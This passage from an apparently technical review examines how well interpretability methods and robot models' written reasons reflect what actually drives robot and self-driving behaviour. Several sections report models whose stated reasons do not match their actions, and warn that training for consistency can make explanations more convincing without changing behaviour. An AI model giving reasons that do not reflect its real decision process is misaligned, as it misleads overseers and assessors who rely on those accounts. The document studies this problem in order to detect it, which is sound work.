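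Their controls also raise doubts about how special these features are. In π0.5's action expert, weakening a selected feature cut success from 99% to 77%. An equally large change along a direction from principal component analysis, a much simpler technique, cut it to 79.5%. When Jin and colleagues refitted the autoencoder from different random starting points, at most two of the top five features matched. Ahmed and colleagues found more overlap, with two OpenVLA autoencoders sharing over 80% of their named features. An assessor should therefore ask for a refit and disregard any feature that does not reappear.

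*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) suggests another reason general features might look memorised. A gripper's position needs three numbers, but an ordinary feature holds only one. An autoencoder may therefore split the position among many features, each active in only one small region. The study instead lets each feature hold three numbers.

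In 60 trials, the researchers used such features to redirect a robot from the object named in its instructions to another one. The robot put the other object in the basket in 93.3% of trials, compared with 75.0% when they used ordinary features fitted to the same data. They placed the objects and the basket at random each time, so the robot could not have succeeded by replaying a fixed path.

For the hospital, it matters more whether the robot relies on a memorised feature to slow for people than what share of its features are memorised overall. The assessor can check this only by testing the robot with corridors, lighting and clothing that do not appear in the training recordings.

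### What happens when researchers force a feature on

Forcing worked well on OpenVLA. For 12 of the 14 motion concepts that Ahmed and colleagues tested, such as "move up", forcing a single feature raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. The arm ended up 5 to 22 centimetres from its normal path within twenty steps. Forcing random directions instead barely moved it. The two exceptions were downward movements, where the share rose from about 35% to 68% in one set of tasks and 54% in another.

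On π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Forcing the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%. Directions that the researchers had fitted using labels also had the reverse effect, so the autoencoder was not the cause. Something can predict one state and cause the opposite, just as a heater is on mostly when a room is cold but makes the room warmer.

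Ahmed and colleagues do not regard the name as an error, because the feature still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. But anyone using the feature needs to know about the reversal. An engineer who strengthened a reversed "slow down" feature to make the delivery robot more cautious would make it speed up near people.

Switching a feature off can be misleading too. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried, depending on the model, probably because networks spread a concept over several features. If the delivery robot still slowed without its "person ahead" feature, this would not prove that the feature was irrelevant.

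These tests can be dangerous on a physical robot, because strong changes to features can cause large, sudden movements. Jin and colleagues therefore limited how far they changed features on their robot. Testers should change the delivery robot's features in simulation first, and keep people out of the corridor when they repeat the test on the real robot.

### Detecting failures from activations

MIND also monitors the named features while the robot works. It records whether each feature is on, what fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on, and how often it switched on or off. A formula combines these numbers into a score, and MIND raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

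Ahmed and colleagues measured how well the score separates failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For π0.5 in simulation, the named features scored 0.991, against 0.988 for a monitor that used the raw activations. With 77 failures and 88 successes, the two are effectively tied. The named features produced false alarms in 3% of successful runs, against 6% for the raw activations, but that is only about three runs against about five. They also detected failures sooner, a median of 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. Restricting the monitor to named features therefore did not worsen its performance in this test.

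Detection was much weaker on the physical robot. The named features scored 0.70 on a task with a pot and a lid and 0.60 on one with cups, while the raw activations scored 0.74 and 0.61. All four scores are compatible with chance. Of the variants the researchers had specified in advance, the best caught 8 of the 11 pot-and-lid failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful runs.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to how short the failures were. An operator stopped the physical arm about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed run showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. The small number of runs does not explain the weak results, because the OpenVLA monitor still reached a median score of at least 0.86 when they trained it on equally few simulated runs.

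The delivery robot's failures would be even shorter. At 20 steps a second, a ten-step delay lasts half a second. If the robot failed to slow for a nurse walking towards it from two metres away, they would collide in about 0.8 seconds, and the robot would have only 0.3 seconds to stop after the alarm. Such a monitor could help engineers find near misses in the recordings, but it could not replace the laser scanner.

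### Why a good alarm can come with a poor diagnosis

After an alarm, MIND calculates how much each concept contributed to it. If the score is a weighted sum, the calculation is exact. Each number in the sum contributes its weight times its difference from the average for successful runs. Suppose the delivery robot's "slow down" feature has a weight of −2 and is normally on for 80% of frames, but has been off for the last 16. Its contribution is −2 × (0 − 0.8) = 1.6. The score of 0.991 came from a tree-based formula, so this exact calculation is not available for it.

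A language model then writes a short diagnosis from the record of the features. It named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On the physical robot, it was right in 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that the researchers could score and in 4 of 10 cup failures. The main problem was that the records did not contain the information needed to identify the type of failure. A fixed rule applied to the same records did little better, getting 16 of the OpenVLA cases and 4 of the pot-and-lid failures right. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about matters such as the grasp agreed with the record, so it was mostly describing the record accurately.

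A monitor can detect failures if some feature differs between failed and successful runs, but to diagnose them it needs features that differ between kinds of failure. Suppose the delivery robot fails to slow for a man in a wheelchair. The network may not have registered him, or it may have registered him and kept its speed anyway. The "slow down" feature stays off in both cases, so both trigger the same alarm. Only a reliable feature for "person in a wheelchair" could tell them apart. If the list of concepts leaves out wheelchairs, or the feature often stays off when one is present, the diagnosis is unreliable.

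Both problems occurred in the experiments. In π0.5's action expert, Ahmed and colleagues could not find simple directions for the task phases that distinguish one type of failure from another. On the physical robot, features labelled as holding the lid activated briefly in runs where the hand never grasped it. The diagnoses therefore confused failing to pick up the lid with failing to put it in place.

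An engineer who can tolerate two wrong suggestions in ten could not rely on diagnoses that were wrong in 33 of 48 cases. She could still use the alarm to find when a run went wrong, then change the scene herself to look for the cause.

### The access an assessor needs

An assessor who can see only the robot's actions cannot use any of these methods. How much the assessor can check depends on what the maker provides:

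| Access | What the assessor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Stage approaches and change the scene | Reading or forcing features |
| Activations recorded by the maker | Fit an autoencoder, name features and test an alarm | Forcing features, or confirming that the recordings came from the robot's current network |
| Permission to read and change activations on the maker's computers | Force features and compare them with random directions | Working independently of the maker's software |
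| Weights, code and the exact version | Repeat every test independently and calculate how each activation affects the action | Judging which features are memorised, without the training recordings |

An assessor who is allowed to change activations can also check whether the features leave out something important. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layers 16 and 24 with versions rebuilt from the features. These versions captured over 99% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 68% to almost zero. If the delivery robot stopped slowing for people after such a replacement, the assessor would know that the features had missed part of what makes it slow.

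The reversal in π0.5 is a reason to ask for the full weights. With them, the assessor can calculate whether strengthening a "slow down" feature would lower or raise the speed before anyone tries it on the robot. The assessor should also choose the list of concepts and the unseen runs, since a maker could leave out wheelchairs or test the feature names only in familiar corridors. The maker should provide the new weights after each update, because a feature's direction in the old version may represent something else in the new one.

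## Checking whether a robot's stated reasons drive its actions

Some VLAs write one or more sentences about the scene and their decision before they output an action. This stated reasoning appeals to assessors because they can read "Slowing for the nurse ahead" without access to the network's activations. But even when a nurse is there, the robot may be slowing for another reason, as with the robot that slows for floor mats. To test whether the text affects the robot's actions, researchers change the text, or the scene it describes, and measure whether the robot moves differently. Most of this work is on driving models, and much of it is on Alpamayo, an open family of VLAs from NVIDIA.

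### How Alpamayo writes a reason

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a network that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a reason and then predicts a trajectory. A language model writes the reason. An action expert, like the one in π0.5, then computes the trajectory in ten steps, as an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 moments a tenth of a second apart. The action expert uses the language model's stored activations for the images, the motion and the reason, so the trajectory can depend on the reason but doesn't have to.

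NVIDIA trained the network on 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons for the car's behaviour. Human labellers first watch only the two seconds before the car changes its behaviour and note what could have influenced the change. They then watch the next six seconds, pick the car's decision from a fixed list and write a sentence that links the decision to its causes. This order stops them from citing something that happened after the decision. Language models label most of the segments by a similar procedure.

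In a further training stage, the network learns by trial and error from three rewards. For the first, another language model grades each reason from 0 to 5 against a reference. For the second, a program converts the trajectory into simple movements such as "steer left" and awards a point if they match the reason. The third rewards a safe, smooth trajectory close to a human driver's. The second reward trains the network to make the reason and the trajectory agree, but it does not ensure that the reason determines the trajectory.

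NVIDIA reports that this stage improved the agreement by 37% and lists "human-readable decision rationales" among the design's benefits. On its website, NVIDIA claims that the explanations improve safety auditing and build trust. GamesBeat's article on the CES 2026 launch, *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*, likewise describes explainability as "critical to scaling trust and safety". Tang and colleagues, who warn that text can merely look like reasoning, also work at NVIDIA.

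By August 2026, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* listed a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super. Independent researchers have mostly tested the first model, Alpamayo-R1, and version 1.5, so their results may not hold for the newest one.

### Editing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. After each model wrote its reason, they edited the text and had the model compute a new trajectory from the edited text and the same images.

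Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, even when the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also inserted a harmless paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between matching points on the new and original trajectories. Suppose the delivery robot writes "Slowing for the nurse ahead". An engineer replaces this with a paraphrase, "Reducing speed because a nurse is in front", and d is 0.05 metres. She then tries a sentence with a different meaning, "Keeping speed because the corridor is clear", and d is 0.15 metres. The change of meaning accounts for the difference of 0.10 metres.

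To judge whether changing the meaning of a robot's stated reasons has a large effect on its path, Manalu and colleagues compared the shift with the one caused by blanking the cameras. If blanking the delivery robot's camera shifts its path by 0.5 metres and changing the meaning shifts it by 0.1 metres, the change of meaning has 20% of the effect of blanking the camera.

They made five edits. Two removed the content, by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision, by inserting a decision from another scene, having a language model rewrite it, or negating it with a fixed template. The table gives the effects as percentages of the effect of blanking the camera, calculated from the reported averages. DriveLM contributed 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV contributed 349 recorded driving events.

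| Model and data | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

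AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing text than to a changed decision, so the presence of text affected them much more than its content. Alpamayo-R1 responded to one kind of changed decision and hardly to the other two. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three, but its largest response was about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting its text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, which suggests that the images and the car's motion were usually enough to produce the path.

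Blanking the cameras is an extreme change, so an effect 19% as large is not necessarily small. For Alpamayo-1.5, editing the text shifted the path by 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at its end, enough to matter when passing a cyclist. But these figures measure distance, not direction, so they do not show whether the car did what the edited text described.

It can be safer if a robot's stated reasons have only a weak effect on its actions. If a fault replaced "Slowing for the nurse ahead" with "The corridor is clear", the robot should still slow down. The original sentence could still correctly explain the slowdown if the nurse caused both. To check that, testers have to change the scene rather than the text.

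### Erasing the object named in the reason

For their second test, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the object that a model had named as the cause of its action, such as a stopped truck. One program located the object, another traced its outline through every frame and camera, and people corrected the outlines. A third program filled the gap with plausible background and removed the object's shadows and reflections, which could have revealed it. After the researchers discarded scenes with visible traces, 157 erased objects remained for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then generated a new reason and trajectory.

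The new reasons never treated the erased object as still present, so the text depends on the images. However, the trajectories did not always fit the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had generated text stating that it would move right to pass a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the new text stated that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no rate, so an assessor cannot tell how common they are.

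The delivery robot's assessor can run this test without editing images by taking the nurse or the mat out of the corridor. She should also remove something the stated reason does not mention. If the robot writes "Slowing for the nurse ahead" but stops slowing only when the mat is removed, the stated reason is false, even if it describes the corridor accurately.

### Stated direction and actual direction

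Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with their accompanying paths. In scenes where the text specified a move to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. The path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1.

The agreement between AutoVLA's stated reasons and its movements still does not show that the reasons caused the movements, because one input can cause both. For example, if AutoVLA's driving instruction is to turn left at a junction, the network can write "turn left" and then compute a left turn from the instruction and the images, without using what it wrote.

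The edits support this reading. On DriveLM, the paths with "left" in the text ended a median of 7.06 metres from those with "right". Rewriting the decision moved the end of AutoVLA's path by only 0.39 metres more than a paraphrase did. The AutoVLA figure averages all scenes, including those where the edit concerned speed, but the difference is still large.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, found an even clearer case in ORION. As the car approached an obstacle, light or sign, ORION's text agreed with its changes of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene. The researchers then inserted one reason that had accompanied braking at every step of a run on an empty simulated road. It shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it in 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 metres. A string that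 repeated the word "depicts" shortened it more often and by more, in 90.4% of steps and by 0.846 metres. ORION's text therefore affects its speed, but not through its meaning.

### Could bends and small movements explain Alpamayo's result?

Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction matched the car's actual direction in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as a coin toss would (77 or 78). Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction reveals almost nothing about where the car goes. But the way they measured direction could also explain the result.

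The test measured direction by the sideways position of the path's last point. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second round a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. In 6.4 seconds it covers 64 metres, and the bend alone carries it 64² / (2 × 1,000) ≈ 2 metres to the left of its original heading. If it also moves half a metre to the right within its lane to pass a parked van, the path still ends about 1.5 metres to the left. The test would count this as a contradiction, although the car moved right as the text described.

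Movements of this kind are common in Alpamayo's vocabulary. *Alpamayo-R1* defines an "in-lane nudge" as a temporary shift that crosses no lane line, and an "out-of-lane nudge" as a brief crossing after which the car returns to its lane. If the car has already returned after six seconds, it ends up near the middle, where a difference of a few centimetres can change whether its end point counts as "left" or "right". In Alpamayo-1.5, the median end points for "left" and "right" differed by only 0.01 metres. This could mean that the text has no connection to the path, or that the car made real nudges that the last point does not show.

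AutoVLA's 66 matches out of 74 on the same recordings show that the measure works for some manoeuvres. But AutoVLA specified a side in far fewer scenes than Alpamayo-1.5 did, and if most of those scenes were turns at junctions, its task was easier. Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for bends in the road and no minimum size of movement, so 71 out of 155 is weak evidence that Alpamayo's actions contradict its stated reasons.

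A better test would measure the car's distance from the centre of its lane, take the largest shift and ignore shifts below, say, 20 centimetres. An even better test would keep the scene the same and change only "left" to "right" in the text. The road is the same in both runs, so any difference between the paths must come from the word. The same applies to a delivery robot that steers round beds in a curved corridor.

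### Reasons to stop that do not stop the car

Braking is easier to measure than a nudge, and it matters more to the hospital. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5 on pairs of simulated scenes. The scenes in each pair were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the trajectories the model planned ran into it.

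Neither missing information about the obstacle nor an inability to brake explains the result. A readout from the network's activations detected almost perfectly whether the obstacle was there, so the information had reached the network. The model could also brake. When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and pushed the action expert towards stopping, the share fell to 14.5%. All the remaining cases were at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop.

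To find out what the planned speed did depend on, they removed or replaced one input at a time in 120 real driving clips. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Replacing the reason with a different one changed it least. The camera-blanking effect that Manalu and colleagues used for comparison is therefore itself small beside the effect of the car's previous speed on its planned speed.

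In another simulated test, Cercola and colleagues turned a vehicle that was stopped 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of along it. The share of reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned path became 0.41 metres longer. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so this test does not isolate the effect of the text, but an assessor who read only the reasons would have expected almost every car to stop. Senna, a model that outputs driving decisions in words, chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was a stopped vehicle, although it often described the vehicle.

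The failure also persisted when the car could replan as it drove. In 24 reconstructed scenes, when the researchers placed a stationary vehicle in the lane, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five.

### Evidence that the text does influence Alpamayo

Nguyen and colleagues got a more favourable result for the same model. They drove Alpamayo-1.5 along an empty simulated road and replaced its stated reasons with other text. Text about a pedestrian shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by an average of 0.35 metres, and text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, which rules out the insertion itself as the cause. When the text about a car was kept in place throughout a run, Alpamayo-1.5's vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less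 after 5.9 seconds.

On a second road, the model wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there and got stuck in all four trials. When it was given a text about accelerating instead, it finished every time.

The two studies conflict less than they appear. In both, changing the stated reason shifted a single plan only slightly. On the empty road, these small shifts may have added up, because each time the car slowed, the model planned its next step from a slower speed history. The images also showed nothing that contradicted the inserted text. The simulator's images looked unlike the real recordings Alpamayo was trained on, which probably made the model rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their measured effects as upper bounds.

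Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested whether better reasons lead to better driving. They trained a separate network to predict when a reason Alpamayo-1.5 was still writing would be wrong, and to adjust its choice of words in those cases. A language model rated 75.9% of the reasons correct without this change and 90.0% with it. In 300 simulated scenes where the car driven by the unmodified model had strayed far from the human driver's path, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 scenes, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

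The way the scenes were selected probably does not explain the whole gain. Scenes picked because the first try went badly tend to go better on a second try, but choosing the best of four complete reasons left collisions in the 300 scenes at 15.3%. Alpamayo-1.5's reasons seem to have a real but limited influence on its driving. A hospital could not rely on a robot with such a network to stop just because its stated reason mentions stopping.

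### Knowing the causes and acting on them

A model might write poor reasons because it cannot tell what matters in a scene. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 850 street scenes, sorting the visible objects into three groups. An active object affects the car now, such as a green light that lets it proceed. A dormant object could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. A distractor is irrelevant, such as a car parked well out of the way. In the hospital, the three might be a nurse in the robot's path, a visitor about to step out of a doorway and a poster on the wall.

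These scenes yielded 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Of the imagined changes, 1,000 also have a reference trajectory. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance, which was about 46% because most questions had two possible answers and the rest had four. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points below the general-purpose models with the same language components, which suggests that training a model to drive can weaken its causal reasoning.

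Across models, answer accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with trajectory accuracy. For instance, a model told that the light was red might correctly answer that the car would stop but still plan the original path. Other models changed their paths far too much.

The evidence for this last result is limited. Only ten of the models were built for driving, and with ten data points a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Software also generated the reference trajectories, since nobody can record what a driver would have done in a scene that never happened. And a correlation across models cannot show whether one model's text affects its own actions. Still, the benchmark establishes that good answers about a scene cannot replace tests of the robot's movements.

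### Training for consistent reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to fix the problem during training. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then outputs a trajectory. They trained a second network, Pinocchio, as a critic that compares the description with the image, the justification with the description, the decision with the justification, and the trajectory with both the decision and the justification.

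For the delivery robot, the text might be "A nurse is three metres ahead. She is in the robot's path. Slow down." The first check fails if the corridor is empty, and the last two fail if the robot speeds up.

Pinocchio learned from the verdicts of a large language model, Gemini, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples. Foutter and colleagues then trained the driving model on about 100,000 scenes, with one reward for accurate trajectories and another for passing Pinocchio's checks. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the model had not trained, they compared it with models that had learned from other rewards:

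| Reward in training | Consistent overall | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate trajectories only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Accurate trajectories, and reasons close to reference reasons | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Accurate trajectories, and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The 4% and 18% gains that Foutter and colleagues report are therefore percentage points over the second and first rows, respectively. They came with little loss of accuracy. But Gemini both supplied Pinocchio's training labels and judged the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences.

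A harder test used 66 scenes with hazards such as fires and falling cyclists painted into them. Pinocchio's model recognised the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. Both models failed in more than nine scenes out of ten, and their successes, about five scenes and three, are too few to establish a difference between them.

Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. If the description led to the justification, the justification to the decision and the decision to the movement, each step would fit the one before. An inconsistent text therefore cannot be a complete account of how the action came about. But consistency does not prove that the stated reasons produced the action, because a network can compute its action directly from the image and still write a text that fits.

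The delivery robot that slows for floor mats could pass all five checks. When a nurse is standing on a mat, the robot may write that it will slow for her and then do so. Its text matches both the image and the movement, even though the mat caused it to slow. Only an intervention, such as removing the mat, would show that the stated reason is false.

Training for consistency can make such errors harder to notice. The network can earn the reward by changing either its movements or its explanations to fit the other. If it changes the explanations, they become more convincing while the robot drives as before. A maker that trains this way should repeat the editing and removal tests afterwards, and should not offer the consistency score as proof that the stated reasons are true.

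### Robot arms

Karnik and colleagues ran comparable tests on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated arm. It writes a new reason before every ten movements. In 100 runs for each version of the text, they compared the original with corrected, reversed and meaningless ones:

| Text given to the arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The model's own reason | 86% |
| Corrected reason | 89% |
| Reversed claim about whether the arm holds the object | 87% |
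| Reversed object names | 87% |
| Reversed spatial relations | 88% |
| Reversed action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though with 100 runs the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points. Editing the text did affect the gripper's commands, which differed from the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited steps, depending on the edit. But the changes had no clear relation to the meaning of the edit, and gibberish changed the commands more often than reversing the stated action did. Karnik and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same model, which found that its actions were sensitive to the objects named in the text but not to word order or spatial terms.

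Correcting the reasons as the model wrote them did not help either. The share of correct claims about whether the arm held the object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, while the success rate over 1,509 runs changed from 78.9% to 78.3%. DeepThinkVLA had been trained with reinforcement learning partly to strengthen the link between its reasons and its actions.

Karnik and colleagues also measured whether the gripper's movements matched the model's text. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way within the next ten steps in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the remaining 76.1%, they moved by no more than two millimetres. The 76.1% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because an arm may need more than ten steps to reach an object before grasping it, and a gripper that is already closed cannot close further. After the model wrote that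 it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened, which delay does not explain as easily.

*Do What You Say* (2025) defines the problem for robot arms as a gap between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions. Its method generates several candidate actions while the robot works and chooses one that fits the plan. The text then influences the movement by design, because a different plan can lead to a different choice. The delivery robot's maker could discard any candidate that keeps the robot's speed unchanged after the text "Slow down for the nurse". This would help only if the text mentioned the nurse and at least one candidate slowed in time. Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 on real driving scenes with a stationary object ahead and found that all six of its candidate paths hit the object in 21.5% of cases, so there was no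 safe path to choose.

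## Testing whether an explanation is true of the network

Heat maps, concept scores, named features and written reasons can all be false, and an assessor cannot tell by looking at them. She needs checks that work for any explanation method. She can randomise the network's weights, remove what the explanation names, plant a false cue, generate the explanation again, or try to make a bad policy look good. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) warn in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that studies with people may measure only how convincing an explanation looks, so such studies cannot replace these checks.

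### Turning an explanation into predictions

An assessor can test an explanation only if it implies something that could be wrong. "The robot slows because of the person" implies that the robot will keep its speed if the person leaves and everything else stays the same, and that it will slow for a person who is not standing on a mat. "The robot takes its surroundings into account" implies nothing that a test could contradict, so the assessor should reject it without testing it.

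Many published explanations would fail this step. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, describe how Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined explanations of programs that play Atari video games, in which people had concluded from heat maps that a program followed some strategy. Atrey and colleagues changed the game, for example by mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout, and found that such explanations often failed or could not be tested. They recommended using heat maps to explore a policy but not to explain it.

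Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated the procedure for policies that play Crafter, a survival game. A language model reads an explanation and writes five predictions, each pairing a change to the situation with the action that should follow. A program makes each change, runs the policy and counts the correct predictions. Explanations from a plain language model scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.14 for faithfulness. A system that planned its answer and used tools such as SHAP scored 0.17, and telling it to reflect on its draft barely raised this, to 0.18. When the system instead had to test its claims on the policy before writing the final version, faithfulness rose to 0.46. These scores are useful for comparing methods, but 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements were true, because each explanation is tested on its own set of predictions and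 a simple one may get easier tests.

An easier version of the test uses recordings. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) turns a written explanation into if-then rules and compares the rules' choices with the policy's recorded actions. It also counts the situations that no rule covers, which exposes explanations that are right only because they leave out difficult cases. But recordings contain the same coincidences as the training data. If people and mats usually appear together, a rule that the robot slows for people could match the recorded actions of a robot that slows for mats.

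### Randomising the weights

If engineers replace the network's weights with random numbers, the delivery robot loses what it learned about slowing for a nurse. If a heat map still highlights her, it must reflect the image rather than what the network had learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the network's weights one layer after another, starting from the output, and compared the new heat maps with the original. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, hardly changed even when every weight was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any network.

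Comparing maps by eye was misleading. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the map's values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, were almost unrelated to those in the original map as soon as the top layers were randomized.

In a second version of the check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised the shuffled labels. For the delivery robot, engineers would shuffle the recorded speeds before training the new network, so a picture of a nurse might be paired with full speed. If an explanation method produces the same explanations for the networks trained on shuffled and unshuffled data, it cannot be describing what either network learned.

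The check also works on text explanations. If a separate program still displays "Slowing for the person ahead" after engineers have randomised the robot's policy, the message does not come from the policy.

Later work found limits to the weight-randomization check. According to the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a correct explanation must change when the weights do, but one that changes can still be wrong. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise gets close to the best possible score, because two noisy maps never look alike. They also showed that a good map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomized. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the floor, the floor stays irrelevant. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021)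 found that the result depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on some tasks. An assessor can use this check to find methods whose explanations do not depend on the network, but should not use it to rank the rest.

Huber and colleagues applied this test to policies for four Atari games and found that Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for such policies, produced maps that depended little on the output layer. Its formula added up the changes in the scores of all actions, including those the policy had not chosen. When they counted only the chosen action, the maps depended on the output layer far more. A heat map for the delivery robot could have the same fault if it combined speed and steering, since it might show a bed as a reason for slowing when the bed affects only the steering.

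### Removing what the explanation names

The most direct check is a deletion test, which removes the input that the explanation marks as important and measures how the action changes. In the usual form, described in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the important parts of the input should make the policy perform much worse, while removing the same amount of unimportant input should make little difference. An insertion test starts with all the input hidden and restores the most important parts first.

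A test on a robot has to cover the whole run. *IMPACT-VLA* replaced one type of input, such as the wrist camera, during one phase of a simulated task and let the robot finish. It then ranked the inputs by their effect on success. Removing the inputs it ranked highest reduced success more than removing those ranked highest by a single-frame test, with deletion scores of 0.810 and 0.670 respectively. A random ranking scored 0.278. A maker that measures only the next command may therefore miss inputs whose effects appear several seconds later.

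The test also needs a control, since any damage to an image can disturb a network. *See like a Robot* (2026) covered the target object and the robot in a VLA's spatial input, which reduced success on eight pick-and-place tasks. The robot still succeeded in 51.5% of runs when a mask of the same size covered an irrelevant area, and in 52.5% when the same number of scattered pixels were hidden. The content of the hidden region therefore mattered, not just its size. *VLA-Trace* (2026) compares the effects of hiding the object, the gripper, the robot's body and the background.

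If the policy samples its actions, one pair of runs is weak evidence. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026), which concerns faults in camera images, notes that measuring the benefit of removing a fault requires repeated runs from the same state, with and without the fault. For the delivery robot, this might mean 20 runs from the same spot with the nurse and 20 without her. If the robot slows in 19 of the runs with her and 2 of the runs without her, her presence makes a large difference in that scene.

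Edited images are the main weakness of deletion tests. A grey rectangle where the nurse stood does not look like an empty corridor, and the robot may slow because it has never seen such a rectangle. Huber and colleagues showed that the filling used to hide pixels can determine whether a method beats random maps. They hid the whole screen of Pac-Man, uncovered the pixels that each map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the network's estimate for its original action recovered. With black filling, maps from a method called Occlusion Sensitivity scored 3.08 and random maps scored 0.53. With randomly coloured filling, the method scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. When they made new maps using grey patches instead of black ones, the method scored 2.98 with randomly coloured filling but about the same as random maps with black filling.

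*IMPACT-VLA* was less sensitive to the choice of replacement. Its rankings with four kinds of replacement correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This may be because it replaced whole inputs rather than choosing among thousands of pixels.

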